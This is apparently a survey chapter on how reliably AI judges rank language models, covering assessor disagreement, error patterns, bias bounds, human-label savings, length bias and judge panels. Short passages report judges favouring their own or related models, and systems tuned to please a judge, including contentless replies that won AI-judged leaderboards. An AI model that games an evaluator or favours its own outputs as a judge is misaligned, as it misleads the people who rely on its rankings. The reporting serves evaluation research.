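Researchers who evaluate search engines faced the same problem decades ago with human judges. Since 1992, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run TREC, a series of workshops in which research groups test their search systems on the same documents and topics. Assessors read the documents the systems return and mark each as relevant or not. Critics objected that relevance is subjective and that another assessor would have marked many documents differently.

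Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether disagreement between assessors changes which system comes out best. For each topic in a set from the fourth TREC, NIST had one primary and two secondary assessors judge the documents, using 14 assessors in all. This produced three independent sets of judgments for each of 48 topics, as Voorhees explains in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*. By taking one assessor's judgments for the first topic and perhaps another's for the second, she could build a vast number of equally legitimate answer keys. She ranked the systems under different keys by mean average precision, which is high when relevant documents appear near the top of the results, and compared the rankings.

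The assessors disagreed a great deal, with an overlap of only around 0.4 between two assessors' judgments, where identical judgments would score 1. Yet NIST reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between the rankings, so two answer keys ordered about 97% of the pairs of systems alike on average. (A later paper lists the correlation as 0.890, or about 94% of pairs.) The choice of assessor changed the systems' scores, but the scores mostly rose and fell together. A similar test on question answering gave a mean tau of 0.963 between rankings based on single assessors, according to NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings*.

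Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment on a newer collection whose topics are short queries with no description of what the user wants. Eight researchers re-graded passages for 43 queries on a four-point scale, with two researchers assigned to each query. The two often had different users in mind. For a query about speech disorders caused by cerebral palsy, one imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect, and the other imagined someone with medical knowledge who wanted only the specific link between the conditions. Cohen's kappa between the original and new grades was between 0.11 and 0.19, and about 0.3 when the grades were reduced to relevant or not. System rankings based only on the new grades still had a tau of about 0.88 with the original ranking, and those based on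 a mix of old and new grades had a tau of about 0.90.

Some systems did change rank, however, especially those that used a large language model to order the results or had learned from one that did. Parry and colleagues suspect that developers have reused this collection so often that newer systems are now fitted to the original assessors' opinions. If so, disagreement between assessors would no longer affect all systems equally.

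Early evidence suggests that labels from a language model can also rank systems much as human labels do. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* (2024) compared human labels with those from UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade relevance, for 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. The two sets of labels produced highly correlated system rankings, even though people applied the criteria more strictly than UMBRELA did.

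TREC pools the documents that the search systems found, and an assessor marks each document once. A mistake about a document therefore affects every system that returned it, and none of the systems wrote the text being judged. An AI judge usually reads each system's own writing and gives each answer a separate verdict, so it has many more opportunities to favour one system's style. Voorhees's result shows that rankings can stay similar despite a lot of disagreement when that disagreement has little to do with the systems. We need separate evidence to know whether an AI judge's errors are also largely unrelated to the systems.

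### Errors on close calls

The derivation assumed that the judge is equally likely to err on every prompt. In practice, judges err more often when two answers are close in quality, which makes the ranking easier to recover.

Suppose again that A truly wins on 60 of 100 prompts. On 70 of the 100, the answers are almost equally good, with A slightly better on 35 and B on 35. The other 30 have a clear winner, A on 25 and B on 5. A judge that guesses on the close calls and is always right about the clear ones will be right 65% of the time, like the judge in the first example. But it gives A about half of the 70 close calls and all 25 of A's clear wins, so A's judged win rate is 60% and its lead doesn't shrink. The number of comparisons needed falls from about 1,070 to about 96.

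Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that this is why measures of agreement and consistency indicate little about how well a judge ranks models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which they start from, if A's strength is 19 times B's, A should win 95% of the time, and a verdict for B is strong evidence of an error. If their strengths are 53 and 47, a verdict for either is unsurprising. Flipping a verdict changes the log-likelihood, which the fit maximises, by the logarithm of the strength ratio, which is 2.94 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

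Errors on lopsided pairs do more harm to a ranking than errors on close pairs, mainly because of their direction. When every item meets every other equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit orders the items by their number of wins, and any flipped verdict moves exactly one win. An item has close rivals both above and below it, so errors on close pairs will sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. Errors on lopsided pairs nearly always take wins from strong items and give them to weak ones, which pushes all the win totals towards the middle.

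Brocai and Becker tested the argument in a simulation. They assigned random strengths to a set of items, generated human verdicts from the Bradley–Terry model, and created judges that each agreed with exactly 60% of those verdicts. The judges differed only in whether they spread their errors evenly or made them mainly on pairs with a large gap in strength. The more errors a judge made on such pairs, the worse its ranking was. When the judges agreed with the human verdicts more often, the quality of their rankings differed less because they all ranked the items well.

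They then had six small judges compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, and checked whether each verdict stayed the same when the two texts were swapped. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, gave the same verdict in both orders for 57% of the quarter of school-text pairs closest in readability, and for 96% of the quarter furthest apart. The smaller Gemma-3-4B did so for only 22% of pairs overall, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Yet Gemma-3-4B and GPT-5.4-nano ranked the texts about equally well, with Spearman correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 with the teachers' ranking.

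Across the six judges and two sets of texts, a judge's consistency on the widest-gap pairs correlated at 0.90 with the quality of its ranking, compared with 0.56 for overall consistency and 0.25 for consistency on the closest pairs. Brocai and Becker conclude that overall consistency is too noisy a guide for choosing a judge. But with only 12 data points, the 0.56 is very uncertain, and overall consistency may be more useful than they suggest.

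The experiment also ranked individual texts, whereas a leaderboard ranks the systems that write them. Two systems that differ greatly in overall quality may still write equally good answers to an easy prompt. When the systems are nearly equal, the ranking depends on close comparisons, so a judge that guesses on those won't be much help.

### Do people and judges find the same items hard?

It would be reassuring if judges erred mostly where people are also unsure. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, October 2026) reported that people and judges agree only weakly on which cases are hard, at least for summaries of news articles. Brocai and Becker assume that people and judges do agree on this.

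They used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues had 17 openly available language models, with up to 14 billion parameters, rate the same summaries. To separate hard cases from bad summaries and strict raters, they fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a tool from educational testing, to the human ratings and again to the models' ratings:

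log [P(score is c + 1) / P(score is c)] = quality of the summary − strictness of the rater − difficulty of scoring high on the dimension − threshold between c and c + 1

The fitted model predicts the rating each rater will give each summary on each dimension. If the actual ratings are far from the predictions, something about that case made it hard to rate consistently. Cong and colleagues call the average size of these gaps, ignoring their direction, "residual hardness."

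The two groups' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37. Their estimates of hardness had a correlation of only 0.145 over the 6,400 combinations of summary and dimension, or 0.089 by rank. With only the experts and the judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69. The rank correlation for hardness was still 0.09, so the crowdworkers and the weakest judges were not the reason it was low.

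Judges had particular trouble with consistency. With each group's median hardness as the cutoff, 75% of consistency ratings were hard for the judges and 51% were hard for people. Coherence ratings were hard less often for the judges (35%) than for people (57%). Checking facts against an article may be harder for a small language model, while people may disagree more about what makes a text coherent.

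The low correlations may exaggerate the mismatch between the cases that are hard for people and those that are hard for judges. The human figure for each case rests on only eight ratings, so chance affects it considerably and would keep the correlation low even if the same cases were hard for both. The findings could also both be true because the two studies define a hard case differently. Brocai and Becker call a comparison hard when the two texts are close in quality, while Cong and colleagues call a single text hard when its ratings are erratic.

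A judge can err on cases that people find easy and still rank systems well, as long as those cases are spread evenly across the systems. In SummEval, they were not quite evenly spread. Among summaries from systems that copy sentences from the article, 52% were hard for the judges and 39% were hard for people. Among summaries from systems that write their own sentences, the figures were 49% and 54%. These figures don't show whether the judges scored summaries too high or too low, so they aren't evidence that the judges favoured either kind of system. But they do give reason to doubt that a judge's error rate is the same for all systems.

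### Two score levels and three

Even if a judge treats every system in exactly the same way, its scores may not be enough to rank them. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) consider judges that score answers one at a time. They prove that the number of score levels affects whether the true ranking can be worked out from the judge's scores, given unlimited data but no human labels.

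With two levels, such as pass and fail, it can. Let *s* be the share of good answers that the judge passes and *f* the share of bad answers that it passes, and suppose both are the same for every system. Then

observed pass rate = f + (s − f) × true share of good answers

If a judge passes good answers at a higher rate (*s*) than bad ones (*f*), a system with a larger share of good answers gets a higher pass rate. The systems can therefore be ranked without knowing *s* or *f*. For example, a lenient judge might pass 90% of good answers and 60% of bad ones. Two systems with 70% and 50% good answers would then get pass rates of 81% and 75%, which is the right order. The formula for pairwise comparisons is the special case where *s* = *a* and *f* = 1 − *a*.

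The same reasoning fails with three levels. Suppose a judge gives the following marks, where 1 is bad, 2 is middling and 3 is good.

| | Mark 1 | Mark 2 | Mark 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, judge's marks | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.10 |
| System B, judge's marks | 45% | 10% | 45% | 2.00 |
| System A, true quality if the judge is too generous | 20% | 75% | 5% | 1.85 |
| System B, true quality if the judge is too generous | 45% | 15% | 40% | 1.95 |

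If the judge is perfect, A is better, by 2.10 to 2.00. But the judge may be too generous, giving a 3 to a third of all middling answers and marking everything else correctly. In that case the last two rows give the true quality of the answers, and B is better, by 1.95 to 1.85. The judge's marks are the same in both cases. The judge is equally generous to both systems, but A gains more because it has more middling answers. More prompts wouldn't show which case is true, because they would only measure the same percentages more precisely.

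Vossler and colleagues explain the difference with geometry. With two levels, each system is a point on a line between the judge's typical marks for bad and good answers, and moving the ends of the line doesn't change the order of the points. With three levels, each system is a point inside a triangle whose corners are the judge's typical marks for bad, middling and good answers, and moving the corners can change which system has the higher true average.

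The proof shows only that some rankings can't be recovered with three or more levels. A system that gets mostly 3s is still almost certainly better than one that gets mostly 1s. Finer scales can also work well in practice, as marks from 0 to 100 did in JuStRank. Reducing a scale to pass and fail ranks systems by how often their answers are good enough and ignores how good those answers are.

To find out how much this uncertainty matters, Vossler and colleagues built a statistical model that treats the judge's accuracy as unknown and lets it differ between systems, then used it to rank systems on five benchmarks. On GPQA (science questions), MT-Bench (conversations) and SummEval (summaries), the ranking barely changed when the model allowed judges to treat systems very differently, and its correlation with the original ranking stayed above 0.95. On Omni-MATH (mathematics problems), the correlation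 fell to 0.86, probably because many of the systems had similar scores.

The usual margins of error ignore uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. A standard error such as 0.5/√*n* reflects only the chance involved in which prompts were in the test, and it shrinks as prompts are added even if the judge is misleading. On Omni-MATH, ordinary 95% intervals for the models' ranks contained the true rank only 37% of the time, while intervals that allowed for the judges' unknown accuracy contained it 74% of the time.

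The ranking changed most on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, where the correlation fell to 0.77. Its answers are either right or wrong, so having only two possible grades didn't preserve the ranking once the judges' accuracy could vary between models.

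## When do a judge's errors fail to cancel and distort the ranking?

A judge's errors distort a ranking when they take more wins from one system than from another and the difference is larger than the true gap between the two. Even a judge that is nearly always right can get the order wrong this way. Adding prompts doesn't help, because the new verdicts have the same bias as the old ones.

### How a judge that is right 95% of the time gets the order wrong

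Suppose system A wrote the better answer on 52% of prompts and system B on 48%. One judge is right on 95% of prompts, but all its errors favour B. Those errors fall on prompts that A should have won, so the judge gives A only 47% of prompts and ranks B first. A second judge is right on only 60% of prompts, but its errors don't depend on which system wrote the answer. By the formula for random errors, it gives A 50.4% of prompts on average, which keeps A ahead.

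The second judge needs about 60,000 comparisons for a 0.4-point lead to reach the usual significance threshold. With 1,000 prompts, it would put A ahead about 60% of the time, while the first judge would do so about 3% of the time and its expected lead for B would already be close to significant. Neither judge is much use for systems this close, but adding prompts would gradually correct the second judge's ranking, whereas it would only make the first judge's wrong ranking look more certain.

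The general rule is

A's judged win rate = A's true win rate − share of prompts wrongly given to B + share wrongly given to A

A judge's accuracy depends on the sum of its errors favoring A and its errors favoring B, while the ranking depends on the difference between them. If the first judge's errors were random, it would wrongly give B 2.6% of prompts and A 2.4%, and A would still win 51.8% of prompts.

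Systems at the top of a leaderboard are often nearly equal, so a very small imbalance in a judge's errors can change their order. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top-ranked system on Chatbot Arena comparisons by deleting nine of 49,938 AI verdicts. They searched for the most influential verdicts, so nine random errors would hardly ever have this effect. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully written conversations, they had to delete 92 of 3,355 verdicts to change the top-ranked system.

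### When the system is better than the judge

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how far a judge's agreement with people limits the damage it can do. They consider verdicts with two possible values, such as pass and fail or win and loss, and define the judge's bias towards a system as the judge's average score for it minus the true average. For pass-or-fail marks,

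bias = share of answers wrongly passed − share of answers wrongly failed

A bias that is the same for every system shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. But agreement only loosely limits how much the bias can vary between systems. If the judge is right about a share *r* of each system's answers, its bias for any system can be as large as 1 − *r* in either direction. The judge might overrate one system and underrate another by that much, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only when the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*).

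At 95% agreement, the correct ranking is guaranteed only if the systems differ by more than 10 points, and A and B in the example differ by 4. Dorner and colleagues point out that leading systems commonly differ by a few points at most, so guaranteeing their ranking would require agreement above 99% on every system. These thresholds are for the worst case, and a judge's errors will rarely all point in the most harmful direction.

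A judge's errors can distort the ranking when the judge marks systems that are better than it is. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the judge marks each answer by comparing it with its own. The judge's own answers are right on 80 questions and wrong on 20. System X gets the same 80 right and 5 more, for a true score of 85. System Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more, for a true score of 95. The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong because they differ from its own, and it marks the systems' wrong answers right because they match its own. It therefore gives X a score of 95 and Y a score of 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that the order always reverses completely when there are only two possible answers and every system gets right everything the judge gets right.

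Real systems meet these conditions only roughly. With four possible answers, the judge and the system can make different mistakes, in which case the judge correctly marks the system's answer wrong. Dorner and colleagues tried Llama-3-70B as a judge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which it scores 79%. Its marks put the ten best models on a public leaderboard badly out of order, but did not reverse their order. The example also assumes that the judge relies on its own answer, which is unrealistic for tasks where judging is easier than answering, as when a judge may recognise a good joke that it could not have written.

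### How many human labels can a judge save?

An evaluator who suspects bias can have people mark some of the answers too and use the difference to correct the judge. One method, called prediction-powered inference, calculates

corrected score = judge's average mark + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the answers both have marked

If a judge passes 80% of a system's answers, but its pass rate is 6 points higher than people's on 200 answers that both marked, subtracting the difference gives a corrected score of 74%. On average, this correction gives the true score, however biased the judge is.

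The correction is only as precise as the estimate of the bias. With *N* answers marked by the judge alone and *n* marked by both, the variance of the corrected score is

(variance of the judge's marks) / N + (variance of the difference between judge and human marks) / n

An evaluator can easily collect more judge labels, and so make the first term as small as they like. The second term shrinks only with more human labels. After a few thousand judge labels, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about how biased the judge is for or against this system, rather than about noise in its verdicts, so more judge labels add little.

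A refined version of the method gives the judge's marks less weight when they track the human marks poorly. With unlimited judge marks, it makes *n* human labels as informative as

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels would be without a judge, where ρ is here the ordinary correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones on single answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better when the marks are binary and people mark a random sample of answers. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with people on at least half the answers but no more often than the system is right. In that case, the judge can at most double the value of the human labels.

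A strong system rarely fails, so even a few judge errors can outnumber its failures. Suppose a system gets 90 answers out of 100 right, and the judge fails the 10 wrong answers but also 10 of the right ones. The judge agrees with people 90% of the time, yet half its failing marks are mistakes. ρ² is then 0.44, and 500 human labels are worth 900. High agreement doesn't guarantee even that gain. A judge that passed a random 90% of this system's answers would have no bias and would agree with people 82% of the time, but its marks would be worthless because they wouldn't correlate with the human ones.

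In head-to-head comparisons, the condition in the proof seldom holds, because an average system wins half its comparisons and most judges agree with people more often than that. The formula still applies, and when a system wins half its comparisons according to both the judge and the voters, ρ equals twice the agreement rate minus 1. With a judge that agrees with 65% of votes, 500 votes are worth about 550, and with one that agrees with 85%, they are worth about 980.

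In the experiments, too, the savings in human labels were modest. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the effective number of human labels for some systems but didn't fully double it for any. On MMLU, the gain was often much smaller, and it exceeded a factor of two only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the probability that the judge assigned to each answer, instead of a right-or-wrong verdict, helped somewhat, but the gain still stayed below a factor of two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

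A judge can save more labels when judging is much easier than doing the task. If it makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates, the limit rises from two to four. The limit also assumes that evaluators estimate the judge's bias separately for each system. They could save labels by assuming that a new version of a model gets the same bias as the old one, but they would then fail to correct for the extra bias if the new version had learned to write in a way the judge likes.

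### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Han and Kim, whose data also appeared in the discussion of noisy votes, tested the common claim that judges can disagree with people on many answers and still rank systems well. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis code before collecting the judges' verdicts on the main sample. They predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8.

The votes were from 2025 and covered 33 different pairings of nine systems. The judges saw the same 4,000 pairs of answers as the voters, which makes this a cleaner test than JuStRank. The median kappa of 0.22 fitted the prediction, but the median tau was only 0.67.

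The third results column covers the 23 of 33 pairs in which the votes showed a statistically significant preference for one system. It shows how many of the judge's own significant results for these pairs matched the votes. The last column shows how often the judge failed to settle on the voters' choice in the 23 pairs where voters preferred one system at least 60% of the time.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Significant results that match the votes | Pairs where the judge failed to settle on the voters' choice |
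|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | 1 |

Han and Kim tested how many verdicts each judge needed to reliably pick the system that voters preferred. For each pair of systems, they repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 of the judge's verdicts, and counted a sample size as enough if at least 95% of the samples favoured the voters' choice. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts for 22 of the 23 pairs, while the human votes needed 50 or more for eight pairs. Even with 100 verdicts, Opus, Sonnet and Luna fell short of the 95% threshold for between a quarter and 70% of the pairs.

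Han and Kim see this as a case of Dorner and colleagues' theory, in which bias stops further verdicts from helping. The evidence is ambiguous for Luna because its verdicts barely agree with the votes, and a judge that made very frequent random errors would also need far more than 100 verdicts. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may be why it did so badly. The evidence for bias is stronger for Opus and Sonnet. Their kappas are only a little lower than Haiku's, but Opus failed on eight pairs and Sonnet on six, while Haiku failed on one, so the amount of error probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

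The next table compares how judges and voters scored each company's systems. Each figure is the judge's average score for those systems minus the voters', in percentage points, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
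| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Judged by raw differences in win rate, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all favour systems from the company that made them, but JuStRank showed that a decisive judge will seem to favour every strong system. The voters ranked systems from Google and OpenAI in the first four places and Anthropic's three systems last. Haiku and Flash-Lite raise the win rates of the top four and lower those of the bottom three, as decisive judges would whoever made the systems. Luna does the opposite, and random error would produce some of this effect by pulling win rates towards 50%.

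Neither explanation fits Opus and Sonnet, which gave higher scores than the voters did to Google's systems at the top of the human ranking and Anthropic's at the bottom. Both judges ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters ranked it seventh. The two explanations also don't account for the Mistral and Alibaba systems, which were in the middle of the human ranking and got lower scores from all five judges than from the voters.

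The study is a small preprint, and with nine systems, swapping one pair changes tau by about 0.06. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing the results of the three Claude models. They disclose this and say they dropped it because they had not opened an account with the company that hosted it. Leaving out Luna as well would raise the median tau to 0.78, which is still below the prediction.

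Each comparison had just one vote, and votes record what people like, which may differ from what is correct. The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the small one did, perhaps because they give more weight to accuracy and less to presentation. If so, some of the apparent bias in the table could be better judgment. When a judge's ranking differs from the voters' ranking, the study can't show which is right.

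### Length and style

If one system writes longer answers than another and the judge likes long answers, the judge's errors will favour the first system on prompt after prompt. AlpacaEval's developers tried to remove this effect from their leaderboard statistically. They fitted a model in which the judge's verdict depends on three things:

log-odds that the judge prefers the system to the reference model = difference in quality + effect of the difference in length + effect of the prompt's difficulty

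Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate the system would have if its answers were as long as the reference model's. The developers tested the correction by comparing one GPT-4 model's usual answers with those it gave when told to answer briefly or at length. The uncorrected win rate ranged from about 23% to 64%, and the corrected one from about 42% to 52%. The correction also raised the leaderboard's Spearman correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

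The correction could go too far, since some answers are longer because they contain more of what the user needs. Style also affects human votes. LMArena (2024), as the organisation behind Chatbot Arena was then called, found that its ranking of systems by those votes changed when it controlled for length and formatting. A judge that favoured long answers exactly as much as voters do would reproduce the voters' ranking, so the higher correlation after the correction suggests that AlpacaEval's judge favoured them more than voters do.

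Evaluators can only correct for features they have thought to measure, and much of what sways a judge may be unmeasured. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare answers to Arena Hard's prompts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The five scores left 26% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and as much as 90% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The scores for most of the criteria were also almost perfectly correlated with each other. Good systems tend to be good at many things, which would explain some of this, but a judge may also be scoring well-presented answers as more correct.

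When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into ratings, the unexplained part almost vanished. They argue that the conversion hides the judges' incoherence behind a ranking that looks stable. But the same thing would happen if the unexplained part were random error, which averaging is supposed to remove. Their result shows that the judges don't follow the stated criteria closely, but not whether the ranking is wrong, which depends on whether the unstated reasons for the verdicts favour particular systems.

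### Preference for related models

Many judges rate their own answers more highly than people do. Arena (2026), formerly LMArena, had twelve models judge comparisons from its site and reports that they preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. At that rate, a model that won 40% of human votes would pick itself about 68% of the time. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models and found that stronger models often show more self-preference, so using a stronger judge won't necessarily solve the problem.

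A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are good. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human ratings as an independent measure of quality. Across nine judges and more than 5,000 expert-rated answers, it found that some judges, including GPT-4o, still scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified.

Self-preference is easy to overestimate. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge is likely to misjudge answers to questions it can't answer itself. It may then pick its own wrong answer because it misses the mistake, as it would if another model had made it. They estimate that accounting for this could remove 89.6% of the measurement error in tests of self-preference.

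The cause of self-preference matters more for finding a remedy than for the ranking. If a judge gives its own system too many wins, that system will be ranked too high whether the judge recognises its own style or repeats its own mistakes. Hiding who wrote the answers can help only if the judge is recognising its style. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms made judges less likely to favour their own answers, but the preference returned when they removed more of the differences in style. Judges may therefore also respond to the content of their own answers, which nobody can disguise without changing what is being judged. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% by giving the judge a more structured evaluation to follow.

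Leaving the judge's own model off the leaderboard isn't enough, because the preference extends to related models. Developers often train a new model on text written by a stronger one, and may later use the stronger model, or one from the same family, as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favour such student models and that this bias is harder to detect than others. A student model's name may not show where its training data came from. Excluding every related model can also remove many of the comparisons. In Han and Kim's data, excluding only systems made by the judge's own company would have removed between 31% and 63% of them.

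### Systems tuned to please the judge

Developers can exploit a judge's bias without meaning to when they use the judge to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer has 20 versions that are all equally good, and the judge's bias towards each version varies at random with a standard deviation of 2 points. The version that the judge ranks first will be overrated by nearly 4 points on average, even with unlimited prompts, because the developer has selected the version whose score the judge's bias raises most. This gives the developer an advantage over a rival that submits its only version, even though the judge is no less accurate than before.

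Deliberate tuning can have a much larger effect, and replies with no useful content have won leaderboards that rely on AI judges. A system that rises on such a leaderboard may therefore have improved, or it may have become better at pleasing the judge. Arena relied on this distinction when critics cited gains on an AI-judged benchmark as evidence about Chatbot Arena, replying that such gains are not evidence of how people would vote.

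### Does a second judge or a panel help?

When evaluators have no human votes, they often check a result by repeating the comparison with another company's judge. Han and Kim tested this check with their three cheaper judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. When a single judge found a significant difference between two systems, it matched the voters' preference 80% of the time on average. When two judges found the same significant difference, the average match rose to 90%.

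The whole gain came from catching Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of the 23 pairs, and they were wrong on the same one, so their agreement added nothing. When either was paired with Luna, the two judges found the same significant difference on only eight pairs, and they were right on seven. An evaluator who started with Haiku and added Luna would have lost conclusions on 15 pairs, and 88% of the remaining conclusions would have been right, compared with 96% for Haiku alone. Without human votes, the evaluator can't tell whether the second judge is more like Flash-Lite or Luna.

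A panel can take a vote among several judges instead of requiring them to agree. The majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78 with the human ranking. This was better than Opus, Sonnet or Luna and worse than Haiku or Flash-Lite, so a panel would have been a safer choice for someone who didn't know which judge to use. The panel was not very diverse, however, since Anthropic made three of the five judges.

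The benefit of a larger panel depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*, a panel of *m* judges is worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 are worth only two. Kohli (2026), whose work Han and Kim cite, found strongly correlated errors among nine judges on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The best single judge did at least as well as the panel.

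The same limit applies to a judge's bias towards a system. Averaging across judges reduces the part of the bias that differs between them, such as each model's preference for its own answers, but keeps the part they share. A panel of Han and Kim's judges could offset Opus's bias towards Anthropic's systems with Haiku's bias against them. It would still underrate the systems from Mistral and Alibaba, because every judge on it does.

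Arena's analysis, as Han and Kim summarise it, suggests that judges have a lot in common. Twelve models judged 1,460 English-language comparisons from 2026 and agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve preferred the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

Noise in the votes may account for much of that disagreement. In Han and Kim's data, the three cheaper judges also tended to disagree with the same votes. But such noise largely averages out when systems are compared, and all three judges reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs of systems. Arena's analysis did not examine system rankings, so it doesn't show how much a panel of twelve would have distorted them.

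Han and Kim recommend using a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task. With 200 votes, the margin of error on an agreement rate is about 7 points, which is probably small enough to detect Luna's lower agreement. It is probably too large to distinguish Opus from Haiku, which agree with single votes at similar rates even though one ranks the systems much better. To distinguish them, an evaluator would need enough votes on each pair of systems to compare the judges' rankings.

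## What can a near-perfect rank correlation conceal?

A judge can rank systems almost exactly as people do and still do no better than chance at picking the better of two similar systems. A rank correlation depends on which systems are tested as well as on the judge. If most of the systems differ widely in quality, most pairs are easy to order, and mistakes on the few close pairs barely lower the correlation.

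### Five pairs of near-equals

Suppose ten systems form five pairs. People slightly prefer one system in each pair to the other, and the gap between one pair and the next is large. A judge always orders systems from different pairs correctly but orders the two systems within each pair at random.

Ten systems allow 45 comparisons, of which 40 are between systems from different pairs. The judge gets all 40 right and, on average, half of the other five, so its expected tau is

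τ = (42.5 − 2.5) / 45 = 0.89

Each wrong toss makes two neighbours trade places, which adds 2 to the sum of squared rank differences. With 2.5 wrong tosses on average, the sum is 5, and the expected rho is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 5) / (10 × 99) = 0.97

Even a judge that ordered all five pairs wrongly would have a tau of 0.78 and a rho of 0.94.

A developer usually wants to know whether a new version of a model is better than the last one. In this example, the two versions would form one of the pairs, so the judge would be useless for comparing them despite its rho of 0.97. Adding more pairs of the same kind could also raise the correlation without improving the judge.

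| Near-equal pairs | Systems | Expected tau | Expected rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) point out in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* that tests of AI judges for search engines often involve dozens of very different systems, while the people who use the judges may want to compare a few strong systems or small variations of one. A high correlation on a varied set is good evidence that the judge can separate strong systems from weak ones, which is all some users need.

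### From news summaries to chatbots

Researchers who work on automatic summaries raised this objection before AI judges were common. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that recent papers reported an average improvement of 0.5 ROUGE points on a standard set of news articles. ROUGE counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. But the systems that researchers used to validate ROUGE fell into groups about 5 points apart.

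Deutsch and colleagues recalculated tau using only pairs of systems whose metric scores differed by less than a chosen margin. They used human ratings from two similar datasets, SummEval (16 systems) and REALSumm (25 systems). Over all pairs, ROUGE's tau was 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. Over pairs with ROUGE scores within 0.5 points of each other, it fell to 0.08 and 0, respectively. The tau of BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of words, fell from 0.77 over all pairs on SummEval to 0.42 over the closest fifth.

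A fifth of SummEval's pairs is only 24, so a tau of 0.08 means ROUGE ordered about 13 of them correctly. The human ranking is also uncertain. When Deutsch and colleagues simulated repeating the human evaluation with another 100 articles, the tau between the two human rankings was at most 0.80 to 0.85. They call their figures best estimates and say firm conclusions may need more human ratings. They add that ROUGE may still have guided the field in the right direction, because many small gains, even if some are not real, can add up to a difference large enough for ROUGE to rank the systems correctly.

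*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to eight automatic chatbot evaluators, most of which use an AI judge. The paper reports that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, a family of methods for training models on human or AI preferences, report results from only one of these evaluators, AlpacaEval.

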